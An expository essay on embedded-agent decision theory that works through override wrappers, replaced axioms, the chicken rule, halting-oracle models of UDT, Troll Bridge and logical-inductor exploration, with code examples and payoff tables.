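With a single decision, the wrapper only replaces the agent with a constant program. Open recursion matters when the world asks the agent for more than one choice. In the post's game, the agent first names a prize and then has to choose the same prize again in order to receive it:

```
def two_choices(agent):
    desire = agent(agent, "choose desire")
    reward = agent(agent, "get reward")
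    return desire if reward == desire else 0
```

Suppose that A, with `two_choices` in place of U, is making the first choice. To evaluate 10, it imposes 10 on "choose desire" and runs the game. The game then asks the altered agent for its second choice, on which there is no override. The wrapper runs A for that choice and passes in the altered agent as `self`. This inner run imposes 5 and 10 in turn on "get reward" while the imposed 10 on "choose desire" stays in place. Both choices now have fixed answers, so the game finishes without running A again. These are the payoffs the inner run finds:

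| Imposed first choice | Payoff if the second choice is 5 | Payoff if the second choice is 10 | Inner run returns | Value of the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A therefore returns 10 for the first choice. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, it returns 10 for the second, and it receives 10. The nesting stops at depth two without a default, a random cut-off or an oracle, because each level fixes one more choice and there are only two. The inner run here receives the imposed 10 and responds to it, whereas the inner run in the matching world kept returning the default.

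The agent doesn't need proofs for this, since every run ends and it can calculate the payoffs by running the game. Proofs can be harder to use at depth two. In the second row of the table, the inner run returns 10 because its search for a proof in favour of 5 fails. To prove that the payoff is 10, an outer run would have to prove that a search through all proofs of up to N characters finds nothing, and that proof may itself be longer than N characters. A returns 10 anyway, because 10 is its fallback, but a program that needed the exact payoff would have to run the game or give its inner search a smaller limit.

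Running the game takes much more computation as the number of choices grows. Suppose each choice has two options and the agent does not store results. In a game with two choices, making one of them takes three runs of A, counting the outer one. With three choices it takes 13 runs, and with ten it takes more than 300 million.

According to the post, one can chain overrides to any depth. But the wrapper as printed works for only two choices, because its last line passes on `new_agent`, the program this wrapper built, instead of the `self` it received. Suppose there are three choices and A has forced the first to be 10, giving an altered agent W.

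1. The game asks W for its second choice, which starts the run A(W, "second").
2. This run wraps W again to impose an action on the second choice, and the game asks the result for its third choice.
3. The request passes through both wrappers, and the inner wrapper gives W to A. The override on the second choice has disappeared, and the run is A(W, "third").
4. This run wraps W to impose an action on the third choice, and the game asks for the second. The inner wrapper again gives W to A, so the run is A(W, "second"), which is still waiting for an answer from step 1.

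A simulating agent would never finish, and an agent that uses proofs would again reason about its own search. The broker has the same fault when it forwards a request instead of delegating it. Changing the last line to `return prior_agent(self, situation)` fixes this, because every wrapper then passes down the outermost agent, which includes all the overrides.

Even the corrected wrapper can make a wrong forecast when two outcomes tie. In a version of the mismatch world where the two calls carry the labels "predict" and "act", a program can earn 10 by answering one call with 5 and the other with 10. When A deliberates about "act", imposing 5 leads the inner run to answer "predict" with 10, and imposing 10 leads it to answer with 5. Both actions are worth 10, so A returns its fallback, 10. The same tie occurs when A deliberates about "predict", so it returns 10 there too, and the real payoff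 is 0. The forecasts are wrong because the inner run adapts its other answer to the imposed one. In the real run nothing is imposed, so neither answer adapts to the other. This problem doesn't arise when only one pair of answers is best, as in the post's game, because each deliberation then finds its half of that pair.

### Numbered decisions and replaced axioms

An agent can identify its decision without a label from the world program. The LessWrong post about the coffee drinker suggests that the agent number its decisions. For each action, the agent considers a copy of its original self that takes this action at the decision with the current number and otherwise behaves the same. It chooses an action if it can prove that the corresponding copy has the highest expected payoff.

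Whether the override reaches a predictor's copy depends on how the copy numbers its decisions. If each call in the prediction world starts a new copy with its counter at zero, both calls are decision 1, the override reaches both, and the agent takes one box. If a single agent answers the calls in turn, the prediction is decision 1 and the act is decision 2. The agent can then answer "one box" to the predictor, take both boxes, and collect 1,001,000. This is the correct policy for an agent that can tell when the predictor is asking. A predictor who wanted to predict the act would give her copy the same decision number that the real agent has when it acts.

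A commenter under the same post proposed changing the axioms instead of the agent. For each action x, the agent keeps the usual axioms and the definition of U, but replaces the definition of A with "A returns x" and searches for a proof of the form "U returns y". It then takes the action with the highest y. The original five-and-ten agent also supposed A() = 10, but it kept A's code among the axioms, so the supposition could contradict the code. Replacing the definition leaves only one source for A's output. Another commenter confirmed that the argument from Löb's theorem then fails, because the proof system no longer has the code that leads from a proof to an action.

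The replaced axiom applies wherever the name A occurs in U, as an all-calls override does, while the wrapper applies only to calls that go through the parameter. But replacing all of A with one constant also sets every other decision A makes to that constant. In the mismatch world with labelled calls, the agent earns nothing whichever constant is used, so it would need a separate axiom for each label.

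*Spurious Counterfactuals* describes the goal as building agents that avoid spurious reasoning "despite having full access to their own source code". Agents with the wrapper or the replaced axioms have this access, but they evaluate an action without using the code that would choose it. The second commenter objected that this solves the problem by reintroducing a barrier between the decision process and everything else, which an agent inside its environment doesn't have.

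Some people would welcome such a barrier. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* proposes that an agent model itself, or copies of itself, as though they were other agents. People easily imagine actions they are certain not to take. A cook who would never put her hand on a hot stove still knows in detail what would happen if she did, which is partly why she wears gloves. Under this proposal, she could predict her own imaginary behaviour with the same abilities she uses to predict other people's. The proposal is also meant to describe how a person cooperates with her past and future selves, as when she sets an alarm according to how sleepy she expects to be in the morning.

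As the post notes, this moves the difficulty elsewhere, because it doesn't explain how an agent comes to treat something as external. The altered agent that the wrapper builds is one concrete answer, because it is a separate program that A can run like any other. But an agent can safely treat a copy of itself as another agent only if it keeps track of what else depends on that copy. In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone who regards the predictor's copy of her as a stranger will treat its answer as fixed and take both boxes.

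### Whether the wrapper is causal decision theory

The comment that the wrapper is "basically CDT", meaning causal decision theory, came with a warning that it might fail in problems that updateless decision theory was meant to solve. One can test this in the prediction world by writing the predictor in two ways. `payoff` is the payoff rule from before:

```
def world_with_parameter(agent):
    prediction = agent(agent, "boxes")
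    act = agent(agent, "boxes")
    return payoff(prediction, act)

def world_with_copy(agent):
    prediction = A(A, "boxes")
    act = agent(agent, "boxes")
    return payoff(prediction, act)
```

If the agent is A, both programs do the same thing. They differ only when the agent passed in has been altered, and A passes in altered versions of itself when it deliberates. If the prediction comes from the parameter, imposing "one box" changes the prediction too, so one box is worth 1,000,000 and both boxes are worth 1,000. With the copy, the prediction comes from the unaltered A whatever the agent imposes. An agent that can read the payoff rule can prove that both boxes pay 1,000 more for any prediction, so it takes both, and the copy does too.

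| How the predictor gets her answer | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Act | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the parameter, with the same label as the act | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | one box | 1,000,000 |
| Through the parameter, with a label of its own | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | both boxes | 1,001,000 |
| From a hard-coded copy of A | 0 | 1,000 | both boxes | 1,000 |

The comment is therefore right if the predictor has a hard-coded copy, but wrong if it uses the parameter. The post's author answered that one could use the wrapper to follow any decision theory, which is also roughly correct, because the world program determines which calls the override reaches. In terms of types and tokens, the override reaches exactly the tokens that receive the parameter.

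The absent-minded driver, one of the problems the commenter mentioned, involves no predictor. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second of two exits, but he can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. In a standard version, taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second 4, and driving past both 1. Because the exits look the same, they carry the same label, and the wrapper imposes the same action at both. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he continues. He could do better by continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit, which is worth 4/3 on average, but to find this policy the agent has to impose a probability instead of an action. The causal calculation the commenter had in mind would intervene on one exit and hold the other fixed.

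The hard-coded copy also brings back the circular proof. Suppose the matching world also sets `prediction = A(A, "bill")`, and the agent A takes 5 only if it proves that 5 pays more. Let P be the sentence "U(c5) = 5 and U(c10) = 0". If P has a short enough proof, A returns 5, so the prediction is 5. An altered agent then gets 5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10, so P is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem, A finds a proof of P and takes 5 if its search is long enough. This is Garrabrant's twins example again. This time U(c10) does return 0, so the claim about 10 is not vacuous, but it describes an agent that differs from its own predictor's copy. The wrapper removes the circular proof only from worlds in which every copy of the agent comes through the parameter.

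In `world_with_copy`, A calculates on the assumption that it is the call on the second line. If it might equally be the predictor's call on the first line, it should evaluate overrides there too. As in the prediction world, this uncertainty may lead even a causal agent to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study generalisations of this approach in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

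### Finding the copies

The wrapper gets the right answer in `world_with_parameter` because whoever wrote that program had already identified the predictor's run as a run of the agent. Passing the agent in as a parameter assumes that someone has done this. The agent in *Controlling Constant Programs* has to do it itself.

The assumption is defensible because an author usually writes the world program before anyone has chosen the agent, and so can include a copy of the agent only through the parameter. If the predictor got her copy from the agent's file, a model that starts before the copying will pass the altered agent on to her, but a model that starts at the moment of the decision will include only a file that happens to contain the agent's code. The numbered version avoids this problem for copies made after the agent's creation, because it starts from a copy of the agent as it was then.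 But an agent often has to work with a description of the present, and it then needs a way to recognise its own code.

The LessWrong post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* treats this ability as the difference between the two theories. It divides an agent's reasoning into modules. A Simulator tries to evaluate a piece of code within a fixed number of steps. A Correlator searches, up to a fixed length, for a proof that the code of two functions is similar enough in structure to give the same results. A causal agent has no Correlator. An agent in `world_with_copy` that has one could prove that `A(A, "boxes")` computes the same thing as the call for the act, replace `A(A, "boxes")` with the parameter, and take one box.

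Some copies are easy to recognise. If someone has only renamed the variables, a program can rename them back. If the copy adds f() and g() in the opposite order, the Correlator needs to know that addition is commutative. If a compiler has translated the code into machine instructions, it needs a proof that the compiler preserves behaviour. Each kind of disguise requires more knowledge, and no program has enough for all of them. Suppose that `same` always finishes and correctly states whether two programs compute the same function. Let `always_5` be the text of a program that returns 5, and consider:

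```
def evasive():
    if same(own_source, always_5):
        return 10
    return 5
```

`evasive` returns 10 if `same` answers yes and 5 if it answers no, so `same` is wrong either way, and no such program exists. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, not on the program's text, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Computing the same function as A is such a property.

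An agent can recognise many copies despite Rice's theorem. A Correlator that accepts a program as a copy only when it has a valid proof that it behaves the same way will never accept one that behaves differently, but it will miss some true copies. With a missed copy, as with the hard-coded one in the table, the agent holds the prediction fixed, takes both boxes, and receives 1,000. Someone who knows the limit on the Correlator's proofs can always write a copy that it will miss, for instance by adding a long calculation whose result is always zero.

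The agent must also avoid the opposite mistake of taking the one-line predictor `return "one box"` for a copy. Giving the agent the world program as an input, as a commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* does, helps it tell them apart. The one-line predictor would give the same answer for every world, while a copy of A would change its answer when the world changed. Comparing the predictor with A on several worlds therefore reveals the one-line program, although no finite number of comparisons proves that two programs always agree.

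### Predictors that read more than the output

Even a predictor who uses the parameter may cause trouble if she looks at something other than the returned action. The earlier predictor, for example, read the agent's table of action values. The altered agent has no table, because the wrapper returns the imposed choice before any deliberation starts, so the world program has to specify what she does instead. If she falls back on the earlier agent's table, which favours one box, the prediction no longer follows the override, and taking both boxes appears to be worth 1,001,000. A wrapper could also produce a table with the imposed action on top, but someone would have to invent the numbers, and a predictor who checked them against the payoffs would find that they are wrong.

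In *Troll Bridge*, a LessWrong post about agents that use proofs, the predictor is a troll who responds only to the agent's reasons. The troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason", and the agent concludes that crossing would blow up the bridge. The post objects that the agent rejects crossing because crossing would be a sign of its own insanity, and that the argument for this is circular. The wrapper avoids the circle, since an agent with "cross" imposed on it crosses whatever anyone has proved. But this agent has no reason for crossing. If the troll counts that as a dumb reason, the model shows the bridge blowing up, and the agent using the model doesn't cross. An agent that had calculated that crossing was better would have crossed safely. The override changes the agent's reason for crossing, which is what the troll examines, so the model shows what happens to an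 agent that crosses without thinking.

The same problem arises when other players read the agent's source code, and an update to the post that introduced the wrapper gives an example. The agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program that cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. Suppose each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3. To evaluate cooperation, the agent gives its opponent an altered version of itself that always cooperates. The opponent reads this program, finds that it would cooperate regardless, and defects, so the agent gets $0. When the agent imposes defection instead, the opponent also defects, and the agent gets $1. The agent therefore defects in the real game, as does the opponent, and each gets $1 instead of the $3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

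The author accepts this result as a drawback of the method, which treats reliably making a choice as equivalent to having committed to it in advance, and argues that players who can read each other's code have in effect already committed themselves. However, this opponent sensibly distinguishes a program that always cooperates from one that cooperates in response to it, because it can safely exploit the first.

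An opponent that only runs the other program cannot make this distinction. Cooper and colleagues see one advantage of simulation-based programs as treating any two programs that behave the same way alike. One such program is Oesterheld's, which usually copies the result of running its opponent. An altered agent that always cooperates earns more against it than one that always defects, so the agent cooperates. When Oesterheld's program then runs the real agent, that run evaluates the same two constant programs, finishes, and returns "cooperate", so both players receive $3.

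## Keeping the agent from proving its own output

Vladimir Nesov found another repair in 2011. Unlike the wrapper and the replaced axioms, it leaves A's code among the axioms, but it changes the code so that no supposition about A's output contradicts the axioms. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. People who work on the problem call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

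### The rule and the halting oracle

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which he based on an idea he shared with Nesov, builds the rule into an agent with unlimited power to look for proofs. The agent has a halting oracle, which reports whether a program finishes. To learn whether a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic proves a sentence, the agent asks about a program that goes through all proofs and stops at the first proof of that sentence. In the five-and-ten world, where U pays whatever A returns, the agent looks like this:

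```
def A():
    for a in [10, 5]:
        if provable(avoids(a)):
            return a
    values = {}
    for a in [10, 5]:
        for u in [0, 5, 10]:
            if a not in values and provable(leads_to(a, u)):
                values[a] = u
        if a not in values:
            return give_up()
    return max(values, key=values.get)
```

Here `avoids(a)` is the sentence "A() ≠ a", and `leads_to(a, u)` is the sentence "if A() = a then U() = u". The first loop is the chicken rule, and the rest compares provable payoffs.

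If the system is sound, it proves neither A() ≠ 10 nor A() ≠ 5, so the first loop never returns anything. If the system proved A() ≠ 10, A would return 10, and the system would have proved a false sentence. If it proved A() ≠ 5 but not A() ≠ 10, A would return 5, and the system would again have proved a false sentence.

Supposing that A returns 5 means adding A() = 5 to the axioms. This leads to a contradiction only if the axioms already prove A() ≠ 5, and they don't. The same is true of A() = 10. Each supposition is therefore consistent with A's code, although A is deterministic and only one of them is true.

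The system therefore proves at most one payoff for each action. If it proved that taking 10 yields 0 and also that it yields 10, it could conclude that A does not take 10. The system proves from U's code that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10, so these are the only payoffs it proves, and A takes the 10. A's code tries a payoff of 0 first, which does no harm because the system has no proof of it.

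This argument shows that A() ≠ 5 is true, but the system cannot prove it. The argument assumes that the system is sound, which the system cannot prove about itself. To follow A's code to the last line, the system would have to prove that the oracle answers no in the first loop, which means that some sentence has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so this would amount to proving its own consistency. A stronger system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, can complete the argument for Peano Arithmetic.

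A commenter on Slepnev's post doubted that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call it. Slepnev replied that A asks only about a program that searches through proofs and doesn't itself call the oracle. Those proofs are about A, which does call the oracle, but his argument only needs the proof system to assume that the oracle gives the same answer to the same question.

### What the model guarantees

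If the formal system is sound and proves a payoff for every action, the agent returns the action that the system proves to be best. Slepnev valued this result because it gives "best" a meaning in a deterministic world that contains the agent. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, but that axiom is false. The new system proves that every sentence has a proof, and therefore that A returns 10 at its first check. So it proves A() ≠ 5. Since it is consistent, it does not also prove A() ≠ 10. The real agent therefore finds no proof of A() ≠ 10, then finds a proof of A() ≠ 5 and takes the $5.

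In the prediction world, the system proves from the payoff rule that "one box" leads to 1,000,000 and "both boxes" to 1,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent doesn't need a list of the places where U calls it. If the predictor runs a copy under another name, the agent still takes one box as long as the system can prove that the copy's output equals the agent's. In that case, the hard-coded copy that made the wrapper take both boxes does not change the agent's choice.

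However, the copy has to be very similar to A. Suppose that the prediction in the matching world comes from a program that differs from A only in checking 5 before 10. If the system were inconsistent, each program would return the first action on its list, so the prediction would be 5, the act 10 and the payoff 0. A proof that taking 10 pays 10 would rule this out, and so would prove that the system is consistent. The system therefore has no such proof, and the agent cannot find the payoff of 10, even though the two programs differ only in the order of their checks, which never matters if the system is sound. Slepnev wrote that he had no good solution for games between different programs, and that he did not know where to start when the players' payoffs differ too.

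### Where the Löb argument fails

The five-and-ten argument used the sentence P, "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Its fourth line was □P → A() = 5, which holds because an agent that found a proof of P would take the 5.

With the chicken rule, this line fails. Suppose the system proves P. It also proves from U's code that taking 10 pays 10. Taking 10 would then pay both 0 and 10, so the system proves A() ≠ 10. A finds this proof in its first loop and returns 10, which makes P false. The line becomes □P → A() = 10, and Löb's theorem does not apply because it requires that a proof of P make P true.

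*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent without the first loop. The agent also has a halting oracle, but it only looks up payoffs, trying the possible values for each action in a fixed order that it knows. If the system proves that A avoids some action, every payoff for that action is provable, and the agent records whichever it tries first.

Suppose the agent A first tries to prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 0. If the system proved that A avoids the $10, A would record 0 for taking the $10 and 5 for taking the $5, and would take the $5. The proof would make its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the system does prove it, and A takes the $5.

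Now suppose that, for each action, A first looks for a proof that the payoff is 10, and that A takes the 10 if the actions tie. If the system proved that A avoids the 10, A would record the highest possible payoff for taking it and would take it, making the proof's conclusion false. This search order therefore serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. His proof covers worlds where the payoff depends only on the agent's action and each action's true payoff is provable.

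He still calls the strategy unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. He also leaves open whether such an agent would delete the rule from its code if it could.

### Worlds that respond to the rule

One can write a world that punishes any given program, so a world program that reads A's code and gives zero payoff to any agent containing the chicken rule isn't much of an objection to the rule. Benson-Tilsen's assumption about payoffs also excludes such worlds. A world can cause subtler trouble through what the system proves from the assumption that A takes a given action.

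In the five-and-ten world, the comparison at the end of A's code always selects 10, so A can return 5 only through the first loop, which requires a proof that A does not return 5. Assuming that A returns 5 therefore implies that the system has proved something false. U returns 5 whenever A does, whatever the reason, but another world program could return a value that depends on the reason.

*Troll Bridge*, in which Abram Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a troll who blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a "dumb reason". The troll's response depends on whether the formal system is consistent. The agent gets 0 if it doesn't cross. If it crosses, it gets 10 if the system is consistent and −10 if the system is inconsistent, because the troll then blows up the bridge. Assuming the system is in fact consistent, every program that crosses gets 10.

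Let the agent have the chicken rule and check crossing first, and let Q be the sentence "if A crosses, the payoff is −10". The system can prove each of these steps:

1. Suppose that Q has a proof and that A crosses.
2. A crosses either because the system proves that it won't, or because it has proved that crossing pays more than 0.
3. In the second case, the system has proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it also proves that A does not cross. Either way, it proves that A does not cross.
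4. By A's code, such a proof makes A cross, and the system can verify this. The system therefore proves both that A crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
5. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

So if Q has a proof, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves Q. The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross.

*Troll Bridge* objects to the agent's reasoning, which treats crossing as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent. It does not object to the decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe. The post compares the reasoning with the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Both agents add the action to what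 they know, as if they had observed it instead of choosing it.

An agent that uses probabilities can make the wrong decision. Suppose it takes any action to which it gives probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. A similar argument from Löb's theorem proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent is certain of whatever is provable. It therefore refuses to cross instead of weighing a small risk against a gain of 10, and would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001.

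One reply is that the proof works only because the agent is coded not to cross when the two actions tie. Demski answers that the troll can treat a tie as another dumb reason, which restores the proof. Another commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski responds that a chess player considering a move should work out its consequences without assuming that she must be mad to play it. Otherwise she might avoid a move because it looks mad, when her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

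The chicken rule thus blocks one circular proof but permits another. *Troll Bridge* does not recommend dropping it, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. As an alternative, a reader of Slepnev's post suggested ignoring the claim "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" when the shortest proof that A() ≠ 10 is shorter than the shortest proof of the claim. Slepnev replied that altering the formal system to make some proofs longer could defeat this. Eisenstat and others originally devised the Troll Bridge problem as a counterexample to proposals based on proof length.

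### Clues about the action, and limited searches

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, a LessWrong post, argues that an agent can run into spurious proofs without proving anything about its action. Suppose the agent pictures the number it is about to choose, and never pictures it at any other time. From a brain scan, one might prove that it will picture 5. One can also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. If it chose 10, it would then picture both numbers, which is a contradiction, so one can prove any payoff for choosing 10. According to the post, the chicken rule doesn't help, because nobody has proved which number the agent chooses. A predictor's forecast could replace the mental picture.

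The objection fails against an agent with a halting oracle. If the system can derive a contradiction from the agent choosing 10, it also proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle lets the agent detect every provable sentence, so the agent finds this one and chooses 10, making it false. A sound system proves no false sentences, so the proofs about the mental picture cannot both exist.

An agent that finds only some of the system's proofs lacks this protection. In the comments where he discussed the twins, Garrabrant pointed out that the chicken rule assumes a system closed under deduction. A limited prover might fail to prove "I take 5" but prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the circular argument. If A reads only proofs of up to N characters, it might find one proof that taking 10 pays 0 and another that it pays 10, each almost N characters long. Together they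 prove that A does not take 10, but the combined proof has almost 2N characters, so the first loop misses it. A then uses whichever payoff it tried first.

Letting the first loop read proofs of up to 3N characters would catch this case. But if U runs a long calculation before returning a payoff, the proof of the true payoff may be too long for either loop, and the agent might then find only the spurious payoff.

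An earlier design needs neither the oracle nor the chicken rule. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, another LessWrong post, explains why it works. The agent spends a fixed time collecting proofs of the form "if A() = a then U() is at least u", then takes the action with the highest u. If the system is sound, the agent receives at least that u because, like the agent with a fixed goal, it relies only on the claim about the action it takes. In Newcomb's problem, once it has proved that taking one box pays at least 1,000,000, it must receive at least 1,000,000, so it takes one box. In the five-and-ten world, it takes the 10 for the same reason.

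This guarantee covers only what the agent has had time to prove. If the agent can't prove in time that taking the 10 yields 10, it may take the 5. Slepnev objected that the time limit is a "magic constant" that the programmer must choose and cannot derive from the world program. His model with the oracle removes that constant, but no computer can run it.

### Probabilities for logical sentences

An agent that cannot find a proof in time can still estimate how likely a sentence is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including claims about the output of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities, and refines these probabilities over time. One can think of the probabilities as prices in a market for bets on sentences, where each bet pays 1 if its sentence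 is true. A logical inductor is any method of setting prices under which no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and each time takes the action with the higher expected payoff according to a logical inductor. It may settle on the 5. A trader with most of the market's money can bet that taking the 10 pays 0, with the bet cancelled if the agent doesn't take the 10. These bets push the expected payoff of the 10 down to about 0, so the agent takes the 5 and the trader gets the money back. The trader can repeat this forever without losing anything, much as the sentence "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is vacuously true whenever the agent takes the 5.

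A probabilistic variant of the chicken rule prevents this. If the agent's probability of taking some action is below a small number ε, it takes that action. The trader's bets about the 10 then sometimes count, and the trader loses money because taking the 10 actually pays 10. The agent ends up taking the 10 in nearly all rounds and the 5 in at most about a fraction ε of them.

*Troll Bridge* connects the two rules in small steps. Under the original rule, the agent takes an action if it has proved that it won't. If the agent gives probability 0 to whatever it can refute, the rule can instead be to take any action it gives probability 0. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε gives the rule for logical inductors. Replacing the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of randomness gives ordinary exploration with probability ε.

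Demski and Garrabrant recommend the version based on the agent's own probabilities because it keeps the agent from predicting when it will explore. If the inductor could predict that the agent was about to take the 5, it would give the 5 a high probability, and the rule would not apply. This matters because an agent that could tell exploration from ordinary choice might treat them as separate cases and learn nothing about its ordinary choices from exploring.

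Exploration also has a drawback that the chicken rule doesn't. In a sound system, the chicken rule never actually makes the agent do anything. But an agent that explores with probability 0.001 will explore about ten times in 10,000 decisions, and one of those actions might be to switch itself off. Garrabrant suggested that an agent with its own source of randomness could explore very rarely and simulate the cases in which the random numbers came out differently. This gives sensible results only if the rest of the world isn't also responding to what the agent does in those simulated cases.

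### Exploring an action and choosing it

Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when others can predict the action. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an exploring agent that applies to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals once to explore, she may not have been able to predict it, and she may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The agent then learns that stealing is profitable. But if it became an agent that steals whenever stealing is profitable, she would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

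A variant of the five-and-ten problem gives a numerical example of this. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that its logical inductor assigned, just before the choice, to its taking the 5. Suppose the agent explores with probability ε = 0.01. If it nearly always takes the 5, the inductor assigns that choice a probability of about 0.99, so the agent receives 5 + 99 = 104. When it explores and takes the 10, the probability assigned to the 5 is still about 0.99, so it receives 10 + 99 = 109. It learns that taking the 10 is worth $5 more and begins to do so deliberately. The inductor's probability for the 5 then falls to about 0.01, and the agent receives 10 + 1 = 11. Exploring by taking the 5 now gives it 5 + 1 = 6, so it keeps taking the 10.

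Each exploratory act works like a single-call override, as with the learners in Newcomb's problem. A program that always took the 5 would receive almost 105, but the agent cannot discover this by exploring single acts.

In a version of Troll Bridge for agents that explore, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore, since exploring is not a good reason to cross. The agent then sees an explosion every time it tries crossing as an experiment, although crossing deliberately would be safe. A learner that does no logical reasoning can still do well if it starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, because it then crosses deliberately from the beginning, gets 10 each time, and keeps crossing. According to *Troll Bridge*, which omits the proof, an agent that uses a logical inductor may also cross safely for a long time, but it eventually finds the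 argument from Löb's theorem and refuses to cross from then on.
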